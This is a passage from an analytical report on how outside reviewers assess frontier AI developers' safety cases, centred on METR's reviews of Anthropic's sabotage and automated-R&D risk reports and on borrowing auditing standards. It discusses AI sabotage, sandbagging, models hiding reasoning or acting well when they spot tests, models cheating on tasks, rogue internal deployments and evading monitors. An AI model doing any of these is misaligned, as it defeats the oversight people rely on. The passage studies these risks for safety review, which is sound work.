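Here *P* is the reviewer's confidence in the argument. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in the rewritten specimen case. If the argument is right, the risk is 1 in 15,000 a year, and if it is wrong, the reviewer puts the risk at 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,800, more than five times the developer's limit, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. To meet the limit, the reviewer would need to be about 99.7% confident in the argument. If the argument depended on seven independent components all being true, the reviewer would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

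The reviewer should not report 99.7% as though anyone could measure it. But the calculation shows that improving the estimate of 1 in 15,000 would hardly help, since even reducing it to zero would leave the total risk at 1 in 2,000. The developer would do better to reduce the risk that remains if its argument fails. If releasing the model to only a few customers cut that risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, about 96.5% confidence in the argument would be enough.

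## Reviewing with access to confidential material

The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case worked from published documents and had to reconstruct much of what they needed. By contrast, METR used confidential files, written answers and conversations with staff when it reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments between August 2025 and April 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but in the third review it also said that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the conclusion. Unlike an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, METR had no legal right to this material, so Anthropic decided what to share.

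### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments

Two of the assessments concerned sabotage, by which Anthropic means autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that helps with safety research might do the work badly on purpose. The other concerned the risk that a model could take over research and development (R&D), in AI or another field, and speed it up enough to threaten international security.

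| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk is very low but not negligible | Risk of catastrophe is very low |
| Official review began | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
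| METR's text ready | 28 October 2025 (69 days) | 4 March 2026 (21 days) | 27 April 2026 (52 days) |
| METR's verdict on the conclusion | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| What changed | Anthropic corrected a statement about training and added details | Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped eight objections | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of a staff survey |

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal critique, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic considered nine routes to sabotage and relied on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks; it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them; and it was unlikely to have stable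 dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was low on all nine routes.

METR's main doubt concerned hidden reasoning. Anthropic monitors the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and expected a deceptive plan to show up there. METR thought this might hold for complicated plans but not for simple habits, which a model could have without writing about them. If one of those habits was to behave well whenever a situation looked like a test, the tests would be less reliable than Anthropic claimed. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern.

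The same doubt had grown by the time of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic now claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits that look for such goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives a verdict of "uncertain" on that claim. METR expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed how often this happened or how it affected the results. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 5 runs in which Opus 4.5 had cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 had, although it checked the two models differently. None of this cheating was severe, but if the alignment assessment had missed it, the assessment might also have missed something worse.

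METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had hardly any evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none believed it could.

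METR examined this survey closely in its next review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it.
- Five employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic went back to those five and asked them to clarify, but it did not do the same with the others, some of whom might have moved in the opposite direction.
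- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

METR also had two objections to the argument built on the survey. First, humans might keep control of a research programme's direction while AI did everything else, which could speed up progress dangerously without meeting Anthropic's description of full automation. Second, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

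### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting its reasons

METR did not name a standard of review, but its ratings imply one. For each of Anthropic's main claims, it assessed whether the information was adequate, whether the analysis was rigorous, and whether METR itself agreed. It then graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" reserved for those likely to change the main conclusion. An objection to even very poor reasoning therefore could not be graded critical if METR believed the conclusion for reasons of its own.

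In its review of the section on automated R&D, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed with the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have graded some of the same objections as critical.

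METR was applying something close to correctness review. It reached its own answer, partly on its own evidence, and compared it with Anthropic's. A judge reviewing for reasonableness under *Vavilov* could not have supplied better reasons on Anthropic's behalf, and would have sent the section back because a survey that leaves open any probability up to 50% does not support "very low".

The standards would probably have led to the same conclusion about the pilot. METR found several arguments overconfident or underspecified, but thought the evidence for the most important parts was together strong enough to support the conclusion. A reviewer applying a reasonableness standard can also accept a decision when one of several reasons for it fails, if the others are sufficient.

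The Opus 4.6 sabotage report is harder to classify. METR had doubts about the alignment assessment and about the limits on the model's abilities, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR did not say whether Anthropic's own evidence would have been enough without that record.

Evidence from public use can help only a reviewer who works after release. When Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, there was no record yet of weeks or months of public use without trouble. METR's later agreement helps people judge whether that model is dangerous, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good grounds for its conclusion at the time. A company that reaches a true conclusion by a weak argument may reuse that argument for its next model, even if the conclusion is then false.

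A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer can infer from a lack of public reports. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 50% estimate that a model has the ability in question, the highest probability the survey left open. Suppose also that, if the model has the ability, there is an 80% chance that somebody will publish a credible report of it within two months. Two months without a report would then divide the odds that the model has the ability by five, lowering the reviewer's estimate to about 17%. To reach 1%, the reviewer would need other evidence that is about 20 times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. METR's own tests therefore probably mattered to the assessment.

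Reviewers can avoid much of the confusion by giving each objection two grades, one for how much it damages the developer's argument and one for how much it changes their own view of the risk. The limited answers in Anthropic's survey would then count as a critical problem for the argument but not for the conclusion. With a single grade, the result depends on how much the reviewer knows from other sources, and readers may think the developer's argument was stronger than it was.

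The two grades are also useful for different decisions. When a board must decide now whether to withdraw a model, the reviewer's best answer about the risk matters more than the quality of the developer's writing. To decide whether the same staff should judge the next model, the board needs to know how they reached their answer, so METR's criticism of the automated R&D section should carry more weight in that decision than its agreement.

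### What Anthropic's policy asks of reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an external review to address four subjects: adequacy of information, analytical rigour, areas of disagreement, and recommendations for reducing risk. Anthropic introduced these provisions in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. METR had organised its pilot review under the same headings four months earlier, which suggests that it did not take them from the policy.

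The two organisations may well have worked from a shared draft. Anthropic published the pilot as practice for possible future obligations under its policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR wrote in its review of the pilot that it was asked to judge Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, which later also appeared in the policy. So the criteria for redactions seem to have come from Anthropic, while the headings for the substance could have come from either side. The policy does not include METR's severity grades.

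The headings are the same, but METR gives one of them a narrower meaning. Under Anthropic's policy, the reviewer judges whether a risk report contains enough information to assess the risks. METR instead asked whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, and whether it could easily have cleared up any ambiguity by sharing more. A company can therefore present weak evidence clearly and still get a good rating. In the updated review of the section on automated R&D, METR rated the information behind the main conclusion "sufficient" but said the evidence was inadequate to establish that conclusion. Someone who read only the table could easily miss the second judgment.

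The policy also leaves a gap in when it requires a review. Under both version 3.0 and the version in force since July, Anthropic must complete an external review only if a risk report covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. Whether a model is highly capable depends mainly on how far it could automate or accelerate AI research. METR's third review examined a very similar question. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model could not do this, the policy would not require an outsider to check that conclusion.

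The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close this gap by requesting a review, but it does not have to. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 risk report, and he thought it should at least do so for the next report.

### Judging redactions

A reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. Anthropic's four criteria cover the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether the redacted material affects any of the reviewer's disagreements. The reviewer compares the full and redacted versions and checks each redaction.

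The simplest check is whether the developer has marked every cut where it occurs. METR confirmed this for the pilot, so readers could trust that Anthropic had made no unmarked cuts. The hidden passages described how Anthropic filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations. They also described the state of some internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors and would do little for transparency or safety.

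Reviewers should next check whether the stated reason for each redaction is true. Anthropic made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR found that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR thought it should have cited "operational security" as well. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. These corrections did not affect the verdict, but developers have more reason to label redactions honestly if they expect someone to check.

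Sometimes a developer has a good reason to withhold important material. In the pilot, Anthropic had withheld details of how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed both to judge the conclusion. It recommended that Anthropic publish a summary, and the final report describes the kind of evidence Anthropic shared but omits the figures. The public then knew in general terms what METR's opinion rested on, though they could not check it.

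Suppose the developer in the specimen case redacted the breakdown of its 300 trials "to protect public safety". An attacker would learn from the breakdown only that the model refused 260 times, which anyone who tried the task would soon discover. But readers need the breakdown to see that the trials do not show inability. The reviewer should report that the redaction is unjustified and material, without giving the number of refusals. If the developer will not restore that number, the reviewer can still write that the published account of the trials does not support the claim of inability.

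None of the four criteria covers evidence that the developer never put in its report. The section on automated R&D contained no redactions, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out this material, or the private answers METR received about the Opus 4.6 report. Since July, Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction and to try to give a brief reason, but a company can comply by writing a short report and keeping the rest in another file. Reviewers should therefore list the unpublished evidence the conclusion depends on and apply the same four criteria to it.

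### Relying on statements from staff

Some facts about a model are hard for an outsider to discover even with good access. METR cannot inspect every training run to make sure that nobody trained the model to hide an ability, for example. In the pilot it dealt with this through an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that Anthropic had to confirm or reject with a brief explanation. METR asked whether:

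- anyone had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
- the model had unusual features or tools that METR did not know about;
- training had rewarded or punished the content of the model's written reasoning;
- staff had seen the model do badly on tests deliberately;
- Anthropic knew anything else that researchers would consider essential.

METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to make the answers available to employees, who could notice mistakes, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could also contact others privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist.

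One interview provides little assurance. Suppose one in ten relevant employees knows that an answer is false and would say so. A reviewer who interviews one at random has a 10% chance of finding out, and would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance. Volunteers might be better informed or more loyal than a random employee, so the number needed could be lower or higher.

Asking for details worked better. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This matters because a model that is penalised in training for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without changing the behaviour. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published more about the problem. The staff who filled in the checklist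 had apparently not known enough to answer correctly, and there is no sign that anyone lied.

A reviewer who can't check a statement can still ask who looked, where they looked, and what that person would have expected to find if the statement were false. METR asked whether any employee had used Anthropic's whistleblowing channels to report concerns about the pilot or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. METR had only Anthropic's word for this, but a false answer would be risky because any employee who had made such a report would know it was false.

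Reviewers will still be unable to verify some statements. METR could not directly check Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", which combine the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms. Yet those estimates helped persuade METR that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. In such a case, the reviewer should state that the conclusion depends on the unverified statement and work out how it would change if the statement were wrong. In the specimen case, the developer might state that no unpublished trial had succeeded. If the argument for release would fail without that statement, the reviewer should not treat it as background.

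A developer's private answers can also settle an objection without the public learning why. METR dropped some objections to the Opus 4.6 report after Anthropic responded to them privately, and marked these as "resolved by private correspondence" instead of deleting them. Another objection was that Anthropic had not reported the model's score on a test it considered unreliable. Anthropic told METR that the score was low and then added this to the report, so METR could remove the objection. Publishing the answer in this way is better where secrecy isn't necessary.

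Access can also reduce a reviewer's confidence in a developer's evidence. Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, and both reactions seem right.

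### Commenting on drafts

Showing the developer a draft gives the company a chance to correct misunderstandings. For the section on automated R&D, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. Sending the objections first is sensible because the developer can answer them before the reviewer commits to a conclusion.

The developer can also use the comments to improve its safety case. In the pilot, an earlier draft of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, while the published version had 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic and METR had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. Correcting mistakes before publication is better for safety than leaving them in for the reviewer to criticise, but it meant that by the end METR was judging a text it had helped to improve. A few METR staff had also commented informally on earlier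 drafts before the official review began.

This is a mild form of the self-review threat, and detailed recommendations add to it. METR recommended that Anthropic's next survey have more respondents, more neutral wording, and an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%. If Anthropic adopts these changes, METR will be reviewing a survey it partly designed, and it might notice the improvements more readily than any new problems they cause.

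Reviewers should still make recommendations, which Anthropic's policy asks for, but they can say what the evidence needs to show and let the developer choose how to show it. For example, "The survey must be able to distinguish a 40% chance from a 1% chance" leaves more of the work to the developer than a finished survey question would. Reviewers can also keep a log of comments and changes, and ask a colleague who took no part in the drafting to assess the revised passages.

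### Reviewing a text that changes

If Anthropic revises a report after METR has reviewed it, a single published review will either criticise mistakes that are no longer in the report or leave out how many there were. In the pilot, METR reviewed the last version it received, from 26 October, and mentioned the earlier objections in a footnote. In 2026 it began to publish two reviews, one of the report as received and one of the revised report.

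METR (2026) refers readers to the Opus 4.6 review that covers the original text of 11 February. That text shows more clearly what Anthropic could produce without METR's help, which matters when deciding how far to trust the company's next report. The later version is more useful to readers who only want to know the current state of the argument.

The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised text of 3 March, drops two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had considered almost only reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. METR also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that current training is unlikely to produce such goals. It kept its main objections, to the alignment assessment and the thin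 evidence about the model's limits, which Anthropic could hardly have met by editing the report.

METR's updated review of the section on automated R&D took account of changes that METR expected but Anthropic had not yet published. In the original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one employee in the survey as a "no" although that person had never directly answered the question. METR dropped this significant objection from the updated review because it expected a correction. It listed the dropped objections in an appendix, advised readers to prefer the original review, and promised another review if the public text differed from what it expected in a way that affected its opinion.

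With those safeguards, updating a review on the promise of a correction is defensible, but a reviewer would do better to wait until the correction is made. If the developer never makes it, the updated review will be more favourable than the text deserves until somebody notices. The reviewer could meanwhile leave the objection in place and add that the developer has agreed to fix the problem. Every review should also give the date of the text it covers and an exact copy or identifier, since "the February report" may refer to several files by May.

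The miscounted answer also shows why it helps to return to the same evidence. In March, METR used Anthropic's published account and wrote that all five employees who first gave higher answers later changed them to negative ones. It learned of the error only through correspondence for the next review. The two reviews overlapped in time and used some of the same confidential material, so the mistake was easy to find. A new reviewer starting from the published account might have repeated it.

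A review can also be out of date by the time it is finished. The section on automated R&D covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and when METR finished its review, it had to warn readers that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, and METR took 52. A faster review might have missed the problem with the survey, so a deadline alone will not solve this. The developer can help by sharing evidence as it produces it, before the report is complete.

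Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. A nondisclosure agreement let the company check all the reviews for confidential information. In 2026 it could also veto their publication, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions. Anthropic has already stated in its policy that it will not restrict what reviewers can publish, except for confidentiality.

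Anthropic did not use the veto, even on a review that found its evidence inadequate. METR rephrased one minor objection to the Opus 4.6 report to reveal less about training, and disclosed the change. METR also had permission throughout the process to say publicly that it was carrying out the 2026 reviews. This weakened the veto, because people would have noticed if a review they had heard about never appeared. A reviewer who has to accept a veto should insist on the same permission.

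### METR's own assessment of four companies

In these reviews, Anthropic chose the claim and wrote the argument. METR did both itself in a pilot exercise that it began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March and assesses the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, especially the risk that agents operate without the company's permission (a "rogue deployment").

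The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine unpublished evidence. METR organised its findings around what harm the agents were able to do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

Because this was an independent investigation, METR had no determination to accept or reject. It therefore did not have to choose between reasonableness and correctness review, and it could not give a company the benefit of the doubt for a careful argument. METR could also ask all four companies the same questions, so none could look good merely by choosing an easier claim. But an investigator who sets a company's argument aside learns less about how that company reasons. If Anthropic had made the same mistake about the survey in a document that METR never had to review, METR might have estimated the risk soundly without discovering the mistake.

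METR kept more control over the text than in its reviews of Anthropic. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). A company can still distort a report by blocking disclosure of the facts behind an unwelcome finding. METR addressed this by stating generally that, except where it noted otherwise, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is more useful than a promise of independence because it makes a specific claim that could be false.

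### Evaluators who work inside the company

The deepest access so far has come from placing an evaluator inside a company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring.

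In the pilot, METR had asked Anthropic how accurate its monitors were and read the evidence the company sent. The embedded researcher could try the monitors directly. An embedded evaluator can check much of what an outside reviewer must accept on the word of staff, and may also come across evidence that nobody would have thought to send, such as a safeguard that employees routinely switch off because it slows them down.

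Accenture's evaluators are to have similar access at Anthropic, but evaluators with this access might spend months helping to debug the monitors without ever giving an opinion on whether the company's safety case is sound.

The agreement should therefore name the claims that the evaluator will assess and the systems they may use without asking first. It also needs a rule for discoveries outside those claims. If an evaluator testing the specimen developer's filter sees logs of the 260 refusals, they should be free to report them to the people who will decide on release, even though the refusals are unrelated to the filter. The rule should also cover publication, because an evaluator who has full access but may not publish anything gives the public less information than METR did with five redacted passages and a list of questions.

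## Reaching and reporting a conclusion

Most people who rely on a review will read only its conclusion. A board deciding on a release needs to know whether to go ahead, drop the plan, or wait, and what to wait for. Five verdicts cover these situations, and four of them have rough equivalents in auditing.

| Verdict | When it is right | Nearest auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The determination meets the agreed standard of review, and no open doubt could reverse it | Unmodified |
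| Accept with conditions | It would meet the standard if the developer made specific changes that somebody can check | Qualified |
| Send back | The reasons or the evidence fall short, but the conclusion may still be right | None |
| Reject | The determination fails the standard of review, and better reasons would not save it | Adverse |
| Decline to give an opinion | The reviewer could not get enough evidence to judge | Disclaimer |

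### Choosing the verdict

IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets the rules for departing from a clean opinion. The auditor first asks whether the accounts are wrong or there was too little evidence to tell, and then whether the problem is pervasive. A problem is pervasive if it reaches beyond particular items, could affect a substantial part of the accounts, or is fundamental to understanding them. If the problem matters but is not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that problem. If it is pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion when the accounts are wrong and a disclaimer when there was too little evidence. Ireland's audit supervisor kept the same three opinions and definition in IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

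Qualified opinions work for accounts because a reader can set one doubtful figure aside and still use the others. In a safety case, a doubt about a single step is pervasive if the main claim depends on that step. For example, if a reviewer finds that a filter covers every route except the interface for other businesses, the exception is serious even if it sounds minor, because an attacker would use that interface.

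A reviewer should attach a condition only if meeting it would settle the matter. For example, the reviewer could require the developer to extend a filter to the business interface and let the reviewer confirm that it works there. If the case still needs further tests to confirm that the model is safe, the reviewer should send it back, because nobody knows how the tests will turn out. Reviewers should be especially careful with promises about what the developer will do after release, such as watching for misuse, because if the case would fail without the promise, the public bears the risk whenever the developer breaks it.

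A reviewer in regular contact with a developer can ask for corrections before reporting, as auditors do before they sign accounts. A reviewer who receives a finished document is more like a judge, and may have to send it back even while believing that its conclusion is true. METR was nearly in that position with Anthropic's argument about automated research. It rated the step from the model's limited abilities to a low risk as "uncertain", but agreed with the conclusion because of outside evidence. The report in a case like this should say both that the argument should be sent back and that the conclusion stands.

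Under IAASB rules, an auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole may not include in the same report a clean opinion on one part of them, judged under the same accounting rules. This makes it harder for companies to quote only the favourable parts of an unfavourable report. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects the specimen case can still record how many dangerous requests the filter stopped, but should not add a separate verdict that the filter is "adequate". Even after an adverse opinion, the auditor must describe any other problems they know of that would have changed the opinion. Without a rule like this, a developer could fix one fatal flaw and return months later, only to learn of another that the reviewer had noticed the first time.

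### How much assurance an opinion gives

Two reviewers can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Auditors show the difference by naming a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires enough work to make the chance of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that the filter covers every route to the model. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater chance of error, and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the filter misses a route. The report must warn readers that this assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

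Suppose there are 20 routes to the model and the filter misses one of them. A reviewer who tests 5 routes chosen at random has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. If a reader initially saw a 50% chance that the filter missed one route, this clean result should lower that only to about 43%. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to increase readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount, and this drop hardly does so. A reviewer who tests all 20 routes can use the positive form.

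The level of assurance is separate from the standard of review. A reviewer can be very sure that a determination meets a lenient standard, such as being reasonable, or fairly unsure that it meets a stricter one, such as being correct. The level can also differ within one report. One of the model reports on companies' sustainability statements in IAASB (2025) combines reasonable assurance with limited assurance, which is the lower level. For the specimen case, a reviewer might give reasonable assurance that the filter covers every route and limited assurance on the forecast of how many people will attempt an attack. The reviewer should then add that the conclusion about release depends on both, so that readers don't apply the higher confidence in the filter to the whole case.

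Two levels may be too few for companies that could, in principle, deceive their auditors. For frontier AI, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests several versions of one system from outside; written statements from the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Achievable; early pilots done |
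| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, unredacted safety cases, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
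| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

At the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably not catch a company that sets out to deceive them. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable enough to verify a treaty between rival states. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their projected dates for reaching both assumed that large investments would begin soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year,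 but they call these figures very uncertain. Some of them work for groups that carry out such assessments and so have a stake in demand for audits, although they are frank about how little an AAL-1 audit shows.

METR's reviews of Anthropic have features of the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR read unredacted reports, which Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2, but it learned much of what it knew about training from written statements by staff, as an AAL-1 auditor would. In the specimen case, an AAL-1 auditor would run their own tests but might never learn that the model had refused in 260 of the developer's 300 trials, because access to samples of the testing logs starts at AAL-2.

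A higher level of assurance doesn't mean a better result for the developer, since an auditor could have very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. The level also doesn't determine what the auditor should conclude when the evidence is good but still leaves the risk in doubt.

### When the reviewer cannot tell

Suppose the reviewer has finished work on the rewritten specimen case. The developer's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the evidence supports any figure from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. The reviewer's response should depend on the reason for the uncertainty.

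If the developer could produce better evidence and hasn't, the reviewer should send the case back and name what is missing. If the developer has the evidence and won't share it, the reviewer faces a problem that financial auditors already have rules for. Under IAASB's rules, auditors ask management to remove the restriction, take the matter to the board if management refuses, and look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the gap could be pervasive, they withdraw, or disclaim an opinion if they can't withdraw. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have AI auditors draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite the accounting rules as precedent, but under those rules auditors respond to missing evidence with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, and give an adverse opinion only when they have found the accounts to be wrong. Adverse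 inferences may still suit AI better, because a disclaimer would embarrass a listed company in front of its investors, whereas a developer that is free to release anyway might prefer one to a rejection. A reviewer who withdraws should at least have the right to say so publicly.

Sometimes nobody has the evidence a reviewer needs, or each piece is sound but the reviewer can't tell how the pieces combine. Auditors must disclaim an opinion if several uncertainties could interact in ways that prevent an overall view, even when they have good evidence on each. The IAASB expects this only in "extremely rare circumstances", but it may be normal in frontier AI, where a safety case can depend at once on a model's abilities, attackers' intentions and a filter's weaknesses. If most reviews ended in disclaimers, boards would learn to ignore them, and release decisions would have to be made on some other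 basis.

That something is the default, the rule for what happens when nobody has proved the point. "Not shown to be safe" puts the burden of proof on the developer. "No ground to object" puts it on the reviewer or the public. The specimen case comes out differently under the two:

| State of the evidence | "Not shown to be safe" | "No ground to object" |
|---|---|---|
| Original case: no successes, but only 40 real attempts | Hold back: a 7% success rate remains possible | Release: nobody has seen the model complete the task |
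| Rewritten case: 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 | Hold back: the risk may exceed the limit | Release: the risk may be within the limit |
| Range narrowed to 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 12,000 | Release | Release |
| Range narrowed to 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500 | Hold back | Hold back |

The default matters more when the standard of proof, meaning how sure somebody has to be, is high. If the risk is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the reviewer's range, there is about an 87% chance that it exceeds the limit. The reviewer could then object if the standard were "more likely than not". But if the reviewer must be 95% sure before objecting, the developer can release a model that the reviewer believes is probably too dangerous. Under the opposite default, a 95% standard would require the developer to raise the chance of being within the limit from 13% to 95%. A mandate that assigns the burden of proof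 is therefore incomplete unless it also sets the standard of proof.

The choice of default also affects developers' incentive to look for danger. If the reviewer needs a ground to object, a developer can reduce the risk of an objection by testing less, because the model might succeed in any further trial. A developer that has to show its model is safe has a reason to test more, since going from 40 real attempts to 300 with no successes lowers the highest plausible success rate from 7% to 1%. This is the best argument for placing the burden on the developer, and it holds even for a reviewer who has no opinion about how dangerous current models are.

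The argument against requiring proof is that it may be impossible. Some claims in a safety case are forecasts of how people unknown to the developer will behave, and no testing programme can settle them. A reviewer who insists on proof might therefore hold back every capable model, including one that would replace a more dangerous model already in use. A reviewer who bears none of the harm caused by delay may also be too willing to conclude "not shown".

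Much of this conflict disappears if the developer asks to release the model to fewer customers. Suppose the risk falls in proportion to the number of customers. A trial with 0.5% of them would then carry a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year even at the top of the reviewer's range, so the developer can show that the trial is within the limit without knowing where in the range the true figure lies. The trial also produces evidence about the larger release. The reviewer has to check the assumption of proportionality, which would fail if attackers were more likely than other customers to join the trial, or if somebody stole the model's weights.

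Auditing offers some guidance on which default to use. The negative wording of limited assurance resembles "no ground to object", but an auditor may use it only after doing enough planned work to support it. If the auditor couldn't get the evidence, the IAASB requires a qualified conclusion, a disclaimer or withdrawal. When the mandate doesn't specify a default, a reviewer of a safety case should likewise place the burden on the developer, as is traditional for safety cases, and say openly that this choice decided the verdict. The report should also state what the evidence fails to show in each direction, for example that the developer has not shown that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year and the reviewer has not shown that it is above. A board or minister with the authority to choose another default can then do so.

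A law can set a default outcome for cases where a reviewer reaches no conclusion, even if it doesn't state one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not make release depend on a reviewer's approval, so a model would stay on the market if its reviewer were undecided.

### Disagreement among reviewers

A team that works for months will rarely agree on everything, and leaving the disagreement out of the report makes the verdict look firmer than it is. The team first needs to find out what each member thinks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that members weigh the evidence alone before any discussion, as they should when listing routes to harm.

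Suppose three reviewers separately put the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 1,000, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. There are several ways to combine the estimates:

| Method | Combined risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 1 in 40,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | About 1 in 16,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary average | About 1 in 2,900 | No |

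If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average of their estimates is the correct overall probability. When one of three reviewers estimates a much higher risk than the others, the average depends almost entirely on that estimate, and halving the other two would barely change it. This is appropriate if the worried reviewer has a serious argument, but it also lets one careless estimate decide the result. The team should therefore choose how to combine the estimates before anyone reveals a number, and publish the separate estimates along with the combined one.

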